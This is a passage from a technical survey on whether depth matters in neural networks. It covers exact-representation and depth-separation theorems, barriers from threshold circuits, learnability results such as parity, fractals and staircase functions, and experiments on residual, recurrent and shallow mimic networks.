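In July, Rueß and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, used a computer search to show that two hidden layers can find the largest of up to twelve numbers. They also improved the general formula for the number of layers needed from a base-3 to a base-6 logarithm. In October, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proved that two hidden layers can compute every piecewise-linear function exactly, whatever the number of inputs. Two is the minimum, because one layer cannot find the largest of three numbers.

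The proof uses functions that take the larger of a linear expression and a sum of pairwise maxima. A network can compute each of these functions with two hidden layers. The maximum of n numbers equals a weighted sum of such functions plus a remainder. Each part of the remainder is constant along some direction, so it depends on one fewer variable and can be expressed using maxima of n − 1 numbers. The same argument then applies to n − 1, n − 2, and so on.

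This result shows that extra layers are unnecessary for exact computation, as the universal approximation theorem did for approximation. Every function that a ReLU network with a hundred hidden layers computes can also be computed by some network with two. Any advantage of further layers has to lie in the size of the network or the precision of its weights.

The precision of the weights does affect how many layers are needed. Brunck and colleagues report earlier theorems showing that the tournament's log₂ n layers are necessary if all weights are whole numbers, and that about log₃ n layers are necessary if the weights are decimal or binary fractions. Computers normally store weights as binary fractions, and a network with two hidden layers and such weights cannot find the exact maximum of ten or more numbers, even with perfect arithmetic.

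### What it costs to be shallow

The networks with two hidden layers can be enormous. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, turned the proof into an explicit network that computes the maximum, with formulas for the widths of both layers. For ten numbers, the formulas give 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. A tournament network computes the same maximum with about 30 units in four hidden layers.

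This comparison exaggerates how many units two hidden layers need, because a better design may use far fewer. For six numbers, Zimmermann's formula gives a second layer of 315,872 units. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, found a network with 17 units in the first layer and 41 in the second. A tournament still needs fewer units, under 20 in total.

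Only a lower bound can show that shallow networks have to be large. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved one in January. Depth here includes the output layer, so depth three means two hidden layers. A network of depth k that finds the largest of n numbers needs a width of at least

0.1 · n^(1 + 1/(2^(k−2) − 1)),

as long as k is at least 3 and no more than log₂ log₂ n. The exponent is 2 at depth three, 4/3 at depth four and 8/7 at depth five. For 65,536 numbers, the smallest case in which the theorem covers depth four, the minimum width falls from about 430 million at depth three to about 264,000 at depth four.

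The proof uses the creases in the graph of the maximum function, which has one for each pair of inputs, where those two tie for largest. If the first hidden layer has too few units, Turán's theorem from graph theory yields a group of inputs whose creases that layer does not produce. Setting all the other inputs to very negative numbers then keeps each first-layer unit either always on or always off as the group's values vary between 0 and 1. The layer is now linear, so it can be merged into the next one. This leaves a network with one fewer layer that finds the maximum of the group, and the same argument applies to it.

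These bounds are polynomial. Mathematicians like the maximum because it is a natural function whose slope never exceeds 1, but nobody has proved that it needs exponential width at depth three. Safran proved this for another function in August, in *Every Layer Counts* (2026). That function takes values between 0 and 1 on the unit cube, and its slope grows only like the square root of the number of inputs. A network with three hidden layers and polynomial width computes it exactly, while any network with two hidden layers that agrees with it on the cube needs exponentially many units in its first hidden layer. Together with the October theorem, this means that two hidden layers are always enough, but sometimes only with exponentially many units.

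### One more layer at every depth

The same August paper contains the first exponential separation between every fixed depth and the next. Earlier exponential separations between fixed depths covered only one hidden layer versus two.

For every depth k ≥ 2 and number of inputs d, Safran constructs a function with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 1. A network of depth k + 1 and width on the order of d⁴ computes it, but every network of depth k and width up to 2ᵈ / (2d(k − 1)) has an average squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights. With 50 inputs, a network of depth 3 would need a width of more than 5.6 trillion to get below that error. The proof is recursive. If a network of depth k approximated its function well, a network of depth k − 1 would approximate the previous function in the series, and so on down to a case that is clearly impossible.

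The inputs in this theorem lie exponentially far from the origin. Rescaling can bring them close, but then the function becomes exponentially steep, like Telgarsky's sawtooth. The theorem therefore shows that each additional layer can replace exponentially many units, but for functions that vary on a scale no ordinary dataset would reveal. Safran leaves open whether the theorem still holds for inputs only polynomially far from the origin. An older result explains why that would be hard to prove.

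### Why proofs stop at small depths

*Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) linked the power of extra layers to threshold circuits, which are networks with binary inputs whose units output 1 if a weighted sum is above some level and 0 otherwise. Computer scientists have tried for decades to show that deeper threshold circuits are more powerful than shallow ones, with little success beyond the lowest depths.

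The link runs through the size of the weights. Vardi and Shamir showed how to imitate a ReLU network of constant depth k, however large its weights, by a network of depth 3k + 3 with moderate weights. Most layers of the new network form a threshold circuit. If threshold circuits of every constant depth could shrink to depth k − 2 without growing much in size, the ReLU network could shrink to depth k. A proof that some ReLU network cannot shrink to depth k is therefore also a proof about threshold circuits:

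| A function that a small ReLU network of some larger constant depth can approximate, but not one of depth … | would separate threshold circuits of some larger constant depth from those of depth … | Why this is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, with weights of any size | open for decades |
| 5 | 3 | open for decades |
| 6 or more | 4 or more | open, and most known methods of proof cannot work |

The last row rests on a 1997 theorem of Razborov and Rudich. Most known proofs that some function needs large circuits rely on an easily checked property that many functions have but functions with small circuits lack. Such a property would also distinguish truly random functions from pseudorandom ones, which are easy to compute but which cryptographers believe no efficient test can tell from random. Small threshold circuits of depth four can compute some candidate pseudorandom functions, so a proof of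 this kind that some function needs large circuits of that type would give an efficient way to tell those candidates from random functions.

The obstacle remained in late 2026. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), the best known lower bound on the number of gates is only about n^1.5, even for depth-three threshold circuits with moderate weights.

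Vardi and Shamir's argument assumes, among other things, that nearly all inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin. Safran's theorem for every depth does not contradict the argument, because the theorem uses inputs exponentially far from the origin. The argument also does not cover separating depth three from a larger constant depth, where they found a different difficulty. Earlier separations for continuous inputs used functions of the input's length or of a single coordinate, and Vardi and Shamir proved that for such functions no constant depth above three is better than three.

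This barrier limits what mathematicians can prove, but it is not evidence that the extra layers are useless. Because of it, we should expect to have no proof of an exponential gap between, say, five layers and six for a gentle function on ordinary inputs, whether or not such functions exist. Without a theorem, the argument for networks of ten or a hundred layers on ordinary data has to rest on experiments or on assumptions about the data, such as that the function has the form of a tree.

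### How many pieces real networks have

Telgarsky's count is a maximum, and reaching it takes carefully chosen weights. The sawtooth gains teeth because each layer stretches its output over exactly the range that the next layer folds. If the tent peaked at ½ instead of 1, applying the map again would change nothing, because it leaves every number between 0 and ½ as it is. The output of a network with twenty such layers would have two straight pieces instead of about a million.

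In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick studied where ordinary networks fall between these extremes. They proved that in a ReLU network with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the input space grows in proportion to the total number of units, not exponentially with depth. For a network with 20 hidden layers of 50 units each, the upper bound is 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, pieces along a line. The average is only proportional to 1,000, the number of units, and a single hidden layer of 1,000 units can already produce 1,001 pieces. In their experiments, the number of pieces stayed far below the maximum even after training.

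This weakens the popular explanation that deep networks work because depth gives them exponentially many pieces to fit the data with, since networks in ordinary use do not seem to have that many. It does not affect the other separations, because those do not depend on a large number of pieces along a line. For instance, the maximum of n numbers has at most n pieces along any line. A deep network with a modest number of pieces may also put them in places where a shallow network of the same size cannot.

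Some recent work also examines whether training can find the efficient deep network. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, published in July 2026, proves that networks whose depth grows logarithmically can efficiently learn certain functions that no network of constant depth and polynomial width can approximate.

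## The case that depth matters for what training can learn

Depth separations show that a small deep network can compute some functions that a small shallow one cannot. They do not show that gradient descent will find the right weights, and for some of the best-known functions it provably does not. Some researchers therefore argue that depth helps when a task breaks into steps, so that gradient descent can find simple features in the lower layers and later layers can combine them into harder ones.

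### A small network that training cannot find

A single small hidden layer can compute the parity of a string of bits by counting the ones. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) picked a random subset of the d input bits and trained a network to output 1 if the subset contained an even number of ones and −1 otherwise. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to compute the parity of any subset. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

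The trouble is in the gradient. Write p for the network's output and h for the right answer, and take the squared error ½(p − h)². The slope of the average error with respect to a weight w is

average of (p · g) − average of (h · g),

where g is the rate at which p changes with w. Only the second average depends on which subset is the right one. There are 2ᵈ subsets, and the parities of any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their product averages zero. They therefore behave like perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the second average, added up over all 2ᵈ subsets, come to no more than the average of g². For a random subset, the expected square is at most 1/2ᵈ of that. With 30 bits, the informative part of the slope is typically no more than about 1/33,000 of the size of g.

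The calculation works for any network with any weights, so more layers do not help, and it needs no unproved assumption about which problems are hard to compute. But the formal proof of failure assumes that the algorithm receives each gradient with a small error. Abbe and Sandon (2020) pointed out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that this does not prove that stochastic gradient descent fails. That method computes each gradient from a few random examples, and a suitably designed algorithm can reconstruct the subset from such gradients. Ordinary algebra also solves parity easily, because each example gives one linear equation for the unknown subset.

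### Detail too fine to learn

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied functions that do need depth. They start with the line from 0 to 1 and remove the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. The task is to decide whether a point lies in one of the 2ⁿ short intervals that remain. A network with 10 units per layer and a depth of 2n + 1 can do this by repeatedly folding the two halves of the line onto each other, much as in Telgarsky's sawtooth. A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units.

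Whether training succeeds depends on where the negative examples lie. If many of them lie in the wide gaps from the early rounds, a shallow network can classify a good share of the points correctly. In the hardest case, all of them lie in the tiny gaps from the last round. Suppose this happens when n is 50 and the network has depth 101 and width 100, which is large enough to represent the answer. The 2019 theorem implies that the gradient at the random starting weights is exactly zero with a probability of at least 99%.

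The reason is that the intervals left after 49 rounds have a total length of (2/3)⁴⁹, or about two billionths. Almost certainly, none of the network's 10,000 or so units bends the output inside any of these intervals, so the output is a straight line on each one. The last round makes the outer thirds of each interval positive and the middle third negative, so the two classes have the same centre and their contributions to the gradient cancel for every weight. Random examples would still move the weights a little, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the error is so flat almost everywhere that training is very unlikely to do better than guessing.

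They also trained networks on a two-dimensional version with five rounds and 50,000 examples. With negative examples spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks were more accurate and used their weights more efficiently, and a wide enough network of depth five made almost no errors. Accuracy dropped sharply as the negative examples moved into finer gaps. On the Sierpiński triangle, another fractal, moving them there made no difference to wide enough networks.

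Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that if shallow networks can do no better than guessing on a task, gradient training of a deep network will fail too. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves part of this conjecture. It shows that gradient descent on a deep network cannot learn a function if no network with two hidden layers, even a very wide one, can predict it slightly better than guessing. Telgarsky's sawtooth is such a function. A small deep network can represent it, but the gradient at standard starting weights becomes exponentially small as the number of folds grows.

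The theorem covers only exact gradients averaged over all inputs, and only smooth activation functions, not ReLU. It also fixes the input dimension, so the functions it rules out are extremely steep. Extending it to stochastic gradient descent would require an unproved assumption, such as the security of some cryptographic scheme, because a specially built network that trains on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. The theorem also does not cover Eldan and Shamir's function of the input's length, since networks with one hidden layer seem able to beat guessing on it.

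If the conjecture is right, depth helps most on tasks where a shallow network does fairly well but not very well. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz say that real data often look like this. The July 2026 theorem about logarithmic-depth networks is compatible with the conjecture, because shallow networks may beat guessing on a function they cannot approximate closely.

### Climbing a staircase

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, describe functions that gradient descent can learn in steps. Their simplest example has inputs that are +1 or −1 with equal probability:

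f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Over the eight possible inputs, f averages 1 when x₁ is 1 and −1 when x₁ is −1, so x₁ alone helps to predict it. The last term by itself, x₁x₂x₃, averages zero even when the values of any one or two inputs are fixed, so finding only one or two of the three doesn't help a learner predict it.

In the staircase, some unit first learns to output x₁, because that reduces the error. The remaining error is x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A unit in the next layer that receives x₁ from the first unit and x₂ from the input can compute their product, since (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − 1 equals x₁x₂ when each is 1 or −1. This leaves an error of x₁x₂x₃, which is again a product of two available quantities, x₁x₂ and x₃.

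The saving grows quickly with the number of terms. With 30 inputs, there are 30,045,015 possible products of ten inputs. A learner that learns a ten-term staircase one term at a time has 30 candidates for the first input, 29 for the second and so on, for a total of at most 255.

Abbe and colleagues trained a residual ReLU network with five layers of 40 units, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent on all the layers together. When they trained it on the ten-term staircase with 30 inputs, the error fell almost to zero, and the network learned the terms in order from shortest to longest. A network with the same architecture made no progress when they trained it on the last term alone.

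The theorem covers any sum of such products where, for every product of two or more inputs, the sum also contains that product with one factor removed. The coefficients must be neither very small nor very large. The number of examples and the computing time then grow only polynomially with the number of inputs, the number of terms and the accuracy required.

Unlike the functions in the earlier theorems, the staircase does not need depth to be computed by a small network. Since k threshold units can compute the parity of k bits, one hidden layer of 55 such units can compute all ten terms. Any advantage of several layers must therefore come from making the terms easier to find in training. The experiment compared two targets on one network, so it shows that the missing steps matter, but not how many layers are needed to learn the staircase.

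### Correcting lower layers from above

In the staircase proof, training finishes each layer before starting the next, and small errors in the lower layers could multiply in the higher ones. Abbe and colleagues prevent this by penalising the weights from earlier layers more heavily than the weights from the raw input. They conjecture that this would be unnecessary if all layers trained together, because training the higher layers can improve the features in the lower ones, an effect that Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) described in *Backward Feature Correction*.

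For example, suppose two simple features a and b vary independently, each with an average of 1, and the target is a + 0.2ab. A lower layer that trains alone can output only weighted sums of a and b plus a constant. Its best fit is 1.2a + 0.2b − 0.2, because the product ab tends to rise with both features. Ideally the layer would output just a, but it has also fit part of the 0.2ab term, which a higher layer should learn. If its weights are then frozen, later layers have to work with this mixture. If it instead keeps training while a higher layer learns 0.2ab, only a is left for it to fit, and the extra terms disappear.

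Allen-Zhu and Li call this the key to understanding how networks with many layers learn. They prove that stochastic gradient descent can train very deep networks efficiently on certain hierarchical tasks for which no efficient algorithm was known. They also prove that kernel methods need resources that grow faster than any power of the number of inputs. Abbe and colleagues describe the target functions as networks of squaring units, at most log log n layers deep for n inputs. With a million inputs and logarithms to base 2, that is about four layers.

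### Three results from 2026

Theorems published in 2026 go to greater depths, and they differ in how much help they give the learner.

In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) assumes that every training example comes with a full list of yes-or-no labels at many levels. Each label at the lowest level is the sign of a low-degree polynomial of the input, and each higher-level label is the sign of a low-degree polynomial of simpler labels. For a picture, the labels might range from "this pixel is red" through "curved line" to "leaf". The learner does not know which label belongs to which level.

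Each block of the residual network turns its input x into x + W₂σ(W₁x + b), where σ is the activation function. W₁ and b stay at their random starting values. W₂ starts at zero, so an untrained block passes its input on unchanged. Stochastic gradient descent fits the W₂ of one block at a time, always to all the labels. Daniely proves that the network learns every label with polynomial sample size, width and running time. Earlier theorems of this kind covered only functions computable by circuits of logarithmic depth, whereas some of Daniely's functions need polynomial depth.

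The first block gets the lowest labels right, but perhaps by a small margin, such as an output of 0.2 where the label is 1. The next level is a simple function of exact labels, so further blocks have to push the outputs towards 1 or −1 before the network can learn that level. One block can approximate 1.5z − 0.5z³, which raises 0.2 to 0.296, and a second block can raise that to 0.431. With a million examples, and with Daniely's two margin constants B and ξ set to 10 and 0.1, the guarantee requires more than 5,800 blocks for each level of the hierarchy, though Daniely expects that the bounds are far from the best possible.

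The intermediate labels matter because, without them, the top label could be the output of a cryptographic function, which would probably be infeasible to learn from examples if secure cryptographic functions exist. Daniely argues that people do supply intermediate labels, since the internet contains a huge number of descriptions ranging from very simple to very complex. To support this, Daniely models a teacher's brain as a layered circuit and each extra label as a majority vote among randomly chosen units in it. In this model, a learnable hierarchy almost certainly exists when there are enough such labels.

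In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) give the learner only the final label. They use the random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta and co-workers introduced in 2024. In its simplest form, one of m rules, chosen at random, replaces the label with a pair of symbols. Each symbol is then replaced by a pair in the same way, and after L levels the input has 2ᴸ symbols. Each pair can come from only one symbol, and pairs that come from the same symbol are synonyms. A representation that gives synonyms the same values is abstract in the sense defined earlier.

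Ren and colleagues train a convolutional network with one layer per level, starting at the layer nearest the input. Each layer learns to predict the label from only the first pair at its level. These predictions are poor, but the label's probabilities are exactly the same for pairs that are synonyms, so the layer gives those pairs nearly the same output. It generally gives different outputs to pairs that are not synonyms. The next layer can then treat the outputs as if they were the hidden symbols one level up.

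The number of examples a deep network needs depends on how small the differences between non-synonyms are. For pairs l levels below the label, the differences are about m^(−l/2). Telling apart two probabilities that differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² examples, which here is mˡ, so the lowest level needs the most, about mᴸ. With four rules per symbol (m = 4) and four levels (L = 4), that is 256 examples, apart from factors that grow more slowly. The corresponding estimate for a shallow network is m^(2ᴸ), or about 4.3 billion. Ren and colleagues prove the estimate for the deep network, but the one for the shallow network rests on simulations and heuristic arguments, so the advantage of depth on these data is still a conjecture.

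The proof also assumes that no possible pair is too rare and that the label probabilities of non-synonyms differ enough. Ren and colleagues show that the second assumption holds with high probability for randomly drawn rules. The network's filters must span exactly as many symbols as each rule produces, so its designer has to know the shape of the hierarchy, though not the rules.

Ren and colleagues suggest general conditions under which such layer-by-layer learning works. The target has to be correlated with its lower-level parts, as in the staircase. The lower layer must be able to fit its own part of the target without also fitting the parts meant for higher layers, and the fit has to produce features that later layers can use. The tasks of Allen-Zhu and Li lack this clean separation between layers, so their proof needs joint training, along with a highly specialised algorithm.

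Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, start from the training process instead of a particular kind of data. They assume that each layer's starting weights are tiny, and far smaller than those of the layer before. Early in training, the weights w of a unit then change at each step by approximately

η(c₀u + c₁Cw),

where η is the step size and c₀ and c₁ are random numbers fixed by the starting weights. If z is the list of values from the layer below and y the label, u is the average of y · z, and C is a table of the averages of y · zᵢ · zⱼ for every pair of values in z. Repeated steps amplify the directions in which C has its largest effects. Neural Low-Degree Filtering replaces training with this selection. It keeps the strongest directions, passes random mixtures of them through an activation function, and repeats the procedure for the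 next layer.

When the inputs are again 1 or −1 and the label is x₁x₂, the entry of C for the pair x₁ and x₂ is 1, and the method picks out x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. But if the label is x₁x₂x₃, every entry of u and C is zero, so the first layer finds nothing. Dandi and colleagues conclude that depth is efficient when each stage of the target appears as a simple correlation in the representation built by the earlier stages.

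Dandi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, sorting animals from vehicles. With few examples and short training, it did better than gradient descent applied one layer at a time, in both fully connected and convolutional networks. It also selected features similar to those that gradient descent finds early in training, which supports the approximation for that stage. They offer its wider use as a hypothesis.

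### How far the proofs are from ordinary training

In ordinary training, all the weights start at random values with broadly similar influence, and they all change at the same time. The error signal for a lower layer passes through upper layers that are still changing. The proofs simplify this in different ways.

| Work | What changes at one time | Other departures from common practice |
|---|---|---|
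| Abbe and colleagues | the weights of one unit | squaring units, sparse random wiring, small weights set to zero |
| Daniely | W₂ in one residual block | a label for every level, a special measure of error |
| Ren and colleagues | the weights of one layer | filters that match the hierarchy, predictions from the first pair only |
| Dandi and colleagues | the weights of one layer | starting weights that shrink sharply from layer to layer |

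Layer-by-layer training was also a practical method in 2006, but the layers then learned without labels. In the theorems of Daniely and of Ren and colleagues, every layer learns directly from the labels, because the untrained layers above it either pass values on unchanged or play no part. Fitting one layer on top of fixed features is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The proofs therefore avoid most of the difficulties that might make deep networks hard to train. Ren and colleagues note that guarantees for realistic training of more than three layers are rare.

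Evidence about ordinary training comes from experiments. The network that learned the ten-term staircase function did so with all its layers changing at once. Abbe and colleagues also cite work on real datasets in which networks first fit a simple linear rule and then gradually improved on it. Both observations concern the order in which a network learns simple and complicated functions. A network could learn in that order without keeping the simple features in its lower layers and the complicated ones higher up.

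## The case that depth is refinement or size rather than abstraction

Sceptics accept that deep networks perform well but doubt that each added layer builds a new level of features. They argue that many layers refine features the network already has, and others only add units that a wider, shallower network could supply. Most of the evidence comes from image networks of the 2010s. Work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed parts of it and revised others.

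### Residual networks as collections of paths

Each block of a residual network adds a correction to its input. If y₀ is the input to the first block, then y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) and y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁), where each f is typically two or three ordinary layers. A signal can go through a block's layers or skip them, so two blocks give four paths from input to output, and n blocks give 2ⁿ. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed treating the network as a collection of these paths instead of one long chain.

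"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" (Veit et al., 2016) compares a 110-layer residual network with a 15-layer VGG network, a plain convolutional design without skip connections, both trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced it to guessing. Deleting any one of the residual network's 54 blocks, while keeping the skip connection, made almost no difference, except for a modest rise in error at the few blocks that shrink the image. Swapping blocks also raised the error only gradually. If every block built a new level of features from the one below, deleting or swapping blocks should have ruined the network.

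Deleting a single block has little effect, but deleting many does serious damage. With ten blocks deleted, the network got about 20 per cent of images wrong, roughly triple the 6 per cent or so for an intact network of this kind, though Veit and colleagues call this a slight drop in performance. With twenty deleted, performance fell severely.

Error signals also travel along the paths. In the chain formula for backpropagation, a residual block with slope s contributes a factor of 1 + s, and multiplying out (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)… gives one product for each path. Veit and colleagues measured these products in the trained network and found that they shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. More than 95 per cent of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths. They then trained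 a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of examples, so that the average path went through 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96 per cent, which was not statistically significantly different from the full network's 6.10 per cent.

This also explains why deleting blocks does so little harm. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves about a tenth of the paths that go through ten blocks, but only about one in 2,800 of those that go through 27.

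These results conflict with the idea that a 110-layer network has 110 levels of features. They still allow for features growing more abstract with depth, because a path through 5 to 17 blocks has 10 to 34 layers, which is ample for learning edges, then parts, then objects. The retrained network also used a different selection of blocks for each batch, so it used all 54 over the course of training.

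The comparison with an ensemble, in which separate networks vote, is also loose. Because f₂ is nonlinear, applying it to y₀ + f₁(y₀) does not give the sum of its effects on the two parts. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived an expansion that allows for this. If z is the input to the blocks and each correction Fᵢ is multiplied by a small number λ, the output is

z + λ · Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² · Σ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + …,

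where the first sum has one term for each block and the second has one for each pair of blocks. With 54 blocks, that is 54 terms and 1,431 terms. The terms in the first sum apply single blocks directly to the input, so no block builds on another there. Features built from other features enter only with the second sum. Dherin and Munn point out that the members of this ensemble share weights, unlike those of an ordinary one. They also found that networks of n blocks were more accurate on new images with λ near 1/√n than with λ = 1/n. The larger value gives combinations of blocks more weight relative to single blocks, which suggests, without proving it, that the combinations are useful.

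Two papers extend the path view. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) rates a network by its average path length, so a two-layer block with a skip connection counts as one layer. This average depends only on the wiring, and the gradients in the 110-layer network came from paths much shorter than its average of 54 layers. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) notes that the earlier studies do not identify which interactions between blocks contribute to a particular prediction. It asks whether a trained network relies on a small set of these interactions that changes from one input to the next.

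### Refining one estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explained the deletion results differently. Residual networks for images consist of a few stages, and all the blocks within a stage have outputs of the same size. Greff and colleagues proposed that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features and that later blocks refine the estimate of those same features. On this view, a new level begins only where the size changes, so a 50-layer residual network, which has four stages, would have about four levels of features. Deleting a block would leave the next one with a slightly worse estimate of the same features, which it can still use. The proposal also fits the finding that deleting blocks where the size changes does more harm.

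They wrote A for the value that a feature is approaching and aᵏ for the estimate after block k. Refinement then requires that the error, aᵏ − A, averages zero over all inputs for every block in the stage, so the correction from one block to the next, aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ, must also average zero. In a 50-layer network run on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the average error was close to zero in the first three stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. In the last stage the estimates were too low.

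This is a weak test, since a block could replace a feature with an unrelated one that has the same average and still pass. Chu and co-workers gave a more direct example by showing the nine image patches that most strongly activated a single unit. After the first block of one stage, three of the patches were light sources and six were shiny reflections. After later blocks, eight of the nine were reflections. The unit seems to have kept responding to the same kind of feature while becoming more selective.

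Greff and colleagues wrote that the evidence conflicts only with the idea that every layer forms a new level of abstraction, not with the idea that abstraction grows with depth. They cited an earlier textbook's point that the chain of computations can be much longer than the chain of concepts.

If the blocks in a stage do the same job, one block used several times should be able to replace them. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tried this on vision transformers, which handle small squares of an image much as a language model handles words. They grouped the layers of DINOv2, a widely used model, into phases whose layers have similar representations, and trained one reusable block per phase to reproduce the output of every layer in it. With a simple classifier on top, the original was 84.5 per cent accurate on ImageNet, the version with three blocks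 83.0 per cent and the version with two blocks 81.2 per cent. The gap was larger for labelling every pixel, where the three-block version scored 43.0 and the original 47.5.

Swapping layers within a phase of DINOv2 preserved its accuracy, but swapping layers between phases made its accuracy collapse. This fits the proposal that layers refine features within a level and change them between levels. It does not prove that training produces the pattern, because Jacobs and colleagues could imitate untrained transformers with reusable blocks even more closely than trained ones. Each block also received a learned signal for the layer it was replacing, so its repetitions were not quite identical.

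Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained a transformer with a single repeated block from scratch. With 768 numbers representing each image square and twelve repetitions, it reached 77.9 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 78.9 per cent for twelve separate blocks, and used a tenth of the weights. With 1,024 numbers and 24 repetitions, the figures were 80.5 and 80.8 per cent. The single block did much worse in a narrower network with 384 numbers per square, reaching 68.1 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent for separate blocks.

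The repeated block did not have the same effect each time. Its attention picked out the main object best around the middle steps, while classification stayed poor for about six steps and then improved sharply. Byra and colleagues also followed three units across the twelve steps, and they responded to simple textures early on and to more structured patterns later. Three units are only an illustration, but they show how refinement and growing abstraction can coexist when a network arrives at more complex features by applying one computation to its own results. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) mixes several sets of weights in proportions determined by the step number to preserve this dependence on depth.

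All these networks still carry out about as many steps as the originals. They show that many layers do not need their own weights, but not that a network could work without those layers.

### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

Training a shallow network to copy a deep one directly tests whether the layers are necessary. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, first trained deep networks to identify speech sounds in recordings. They then trained a network with one hidden layer to reproduce the deep networks' scores for every possible answer, minimizing the squared difference. They used the raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 become probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995, and a shallow network trained on these probabilities would almost ignore the first two answers.

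With about 12 million weights, a network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 23.1 per cent when trained on the correct labels, and a network with three hidden layers had 21.9 per cent. When the shallow network was trained to copy a group of nine deep convolutional networks, its error fell to 21.6 per cent. A shallow network with about 180 million weights, trained the same way, reached 20.0 per cent, close to the 19.5 per cent of a single deep convolutional network with 13 million.

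A shallow network of the same size could therefore represent a function as good as the one the three-layer network learned, but ordinary training on the labels did not find it. This counts against the claim that deep networks need fewer units, at least for this task. It is consistent with the argument that depth helps training, and Ba and Caruana concluded that depth "may make learning easier, but may not always be essential". But the input was engineer-designed measurements of the sound's energy at different frequencies rather than raw sound, so people had already done some of the work that lower layers might do.

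Their evidence from images was weaker. On CIFAR-10, the student had to include a convolutional layer, and with about 70 million weights it reached 85.8 per cent accuracy. Its teachers, a group of four convolutional networks, reached 89 per cent. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with networks of equal size and a stronger teacher, a group of 16 networks with eight convolutional layers each, which together were 93.8 per cent accurate. They searched automatically for the best training settings and layer widths for every type of student, so that a poor choice would not explain a failure.

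| Convolutional layers in the student | Accuracy with 1 million weights | Accuracy with 31.6 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of one to five hidden layers) | 66.8% | 74.3% |
| 1 | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| 4 | 91.3% | 92.6% |

A student with two convolutional layers and one million weights slightly outperformed a student with one convolutional layer and more than thirty times as many weights. A student with four convolutional layers nearly matched the best single teacher, which reached 92.8 per cent accuracy. Extra layers did not help students without convolution. With 31.6 million weights, their accuracy fell from 74.3 per cent with two hidden layers to 71.5 per cent with five.

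Urban and colleagues thus included a shallow network with local connections, which Poggio and colleagues' experiment on the same photographs lacked. Several layers of local processing help even when a good teacher makes learning easier. The students could still be shallower than their teachers, so the teachers' eight layers partly helped them learn from labels. Failing to train an accurate shallow network cannot prove that none exists, but the search over settings makes this result harder to dismiss.

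### Width in place of depth

The number of weights in a convolutional network grows in proportion to its depth but with the square of its width. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) uses this to compare very deep, thin residual networks with shorter, wider ones, measuring width as a multiple of the original design's.

| Layers | Width | Weights | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 |
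|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1 | 10.2 million | 4.92% | 22.71% |
| 40 | 4 | 8.9 million | 4.53% | 21.18% |
| 16 | 8 | 11.0 million | 4.27% | 20.43% |
| 28 | 10 | 36.5 million | 4.00% | 19.25% |

The 16-layer network had about as many weights as the 1,001-layer one and made fewer errors on both sets of photographs. Training with smaller batches lowered the 1,001-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 to 4.64 per cent, still higher than the 16-layer network's. Zagoruyko and Komodakis concluded that the power of residual networks comes mainly from their blocks and that depth has a supplementary effect.

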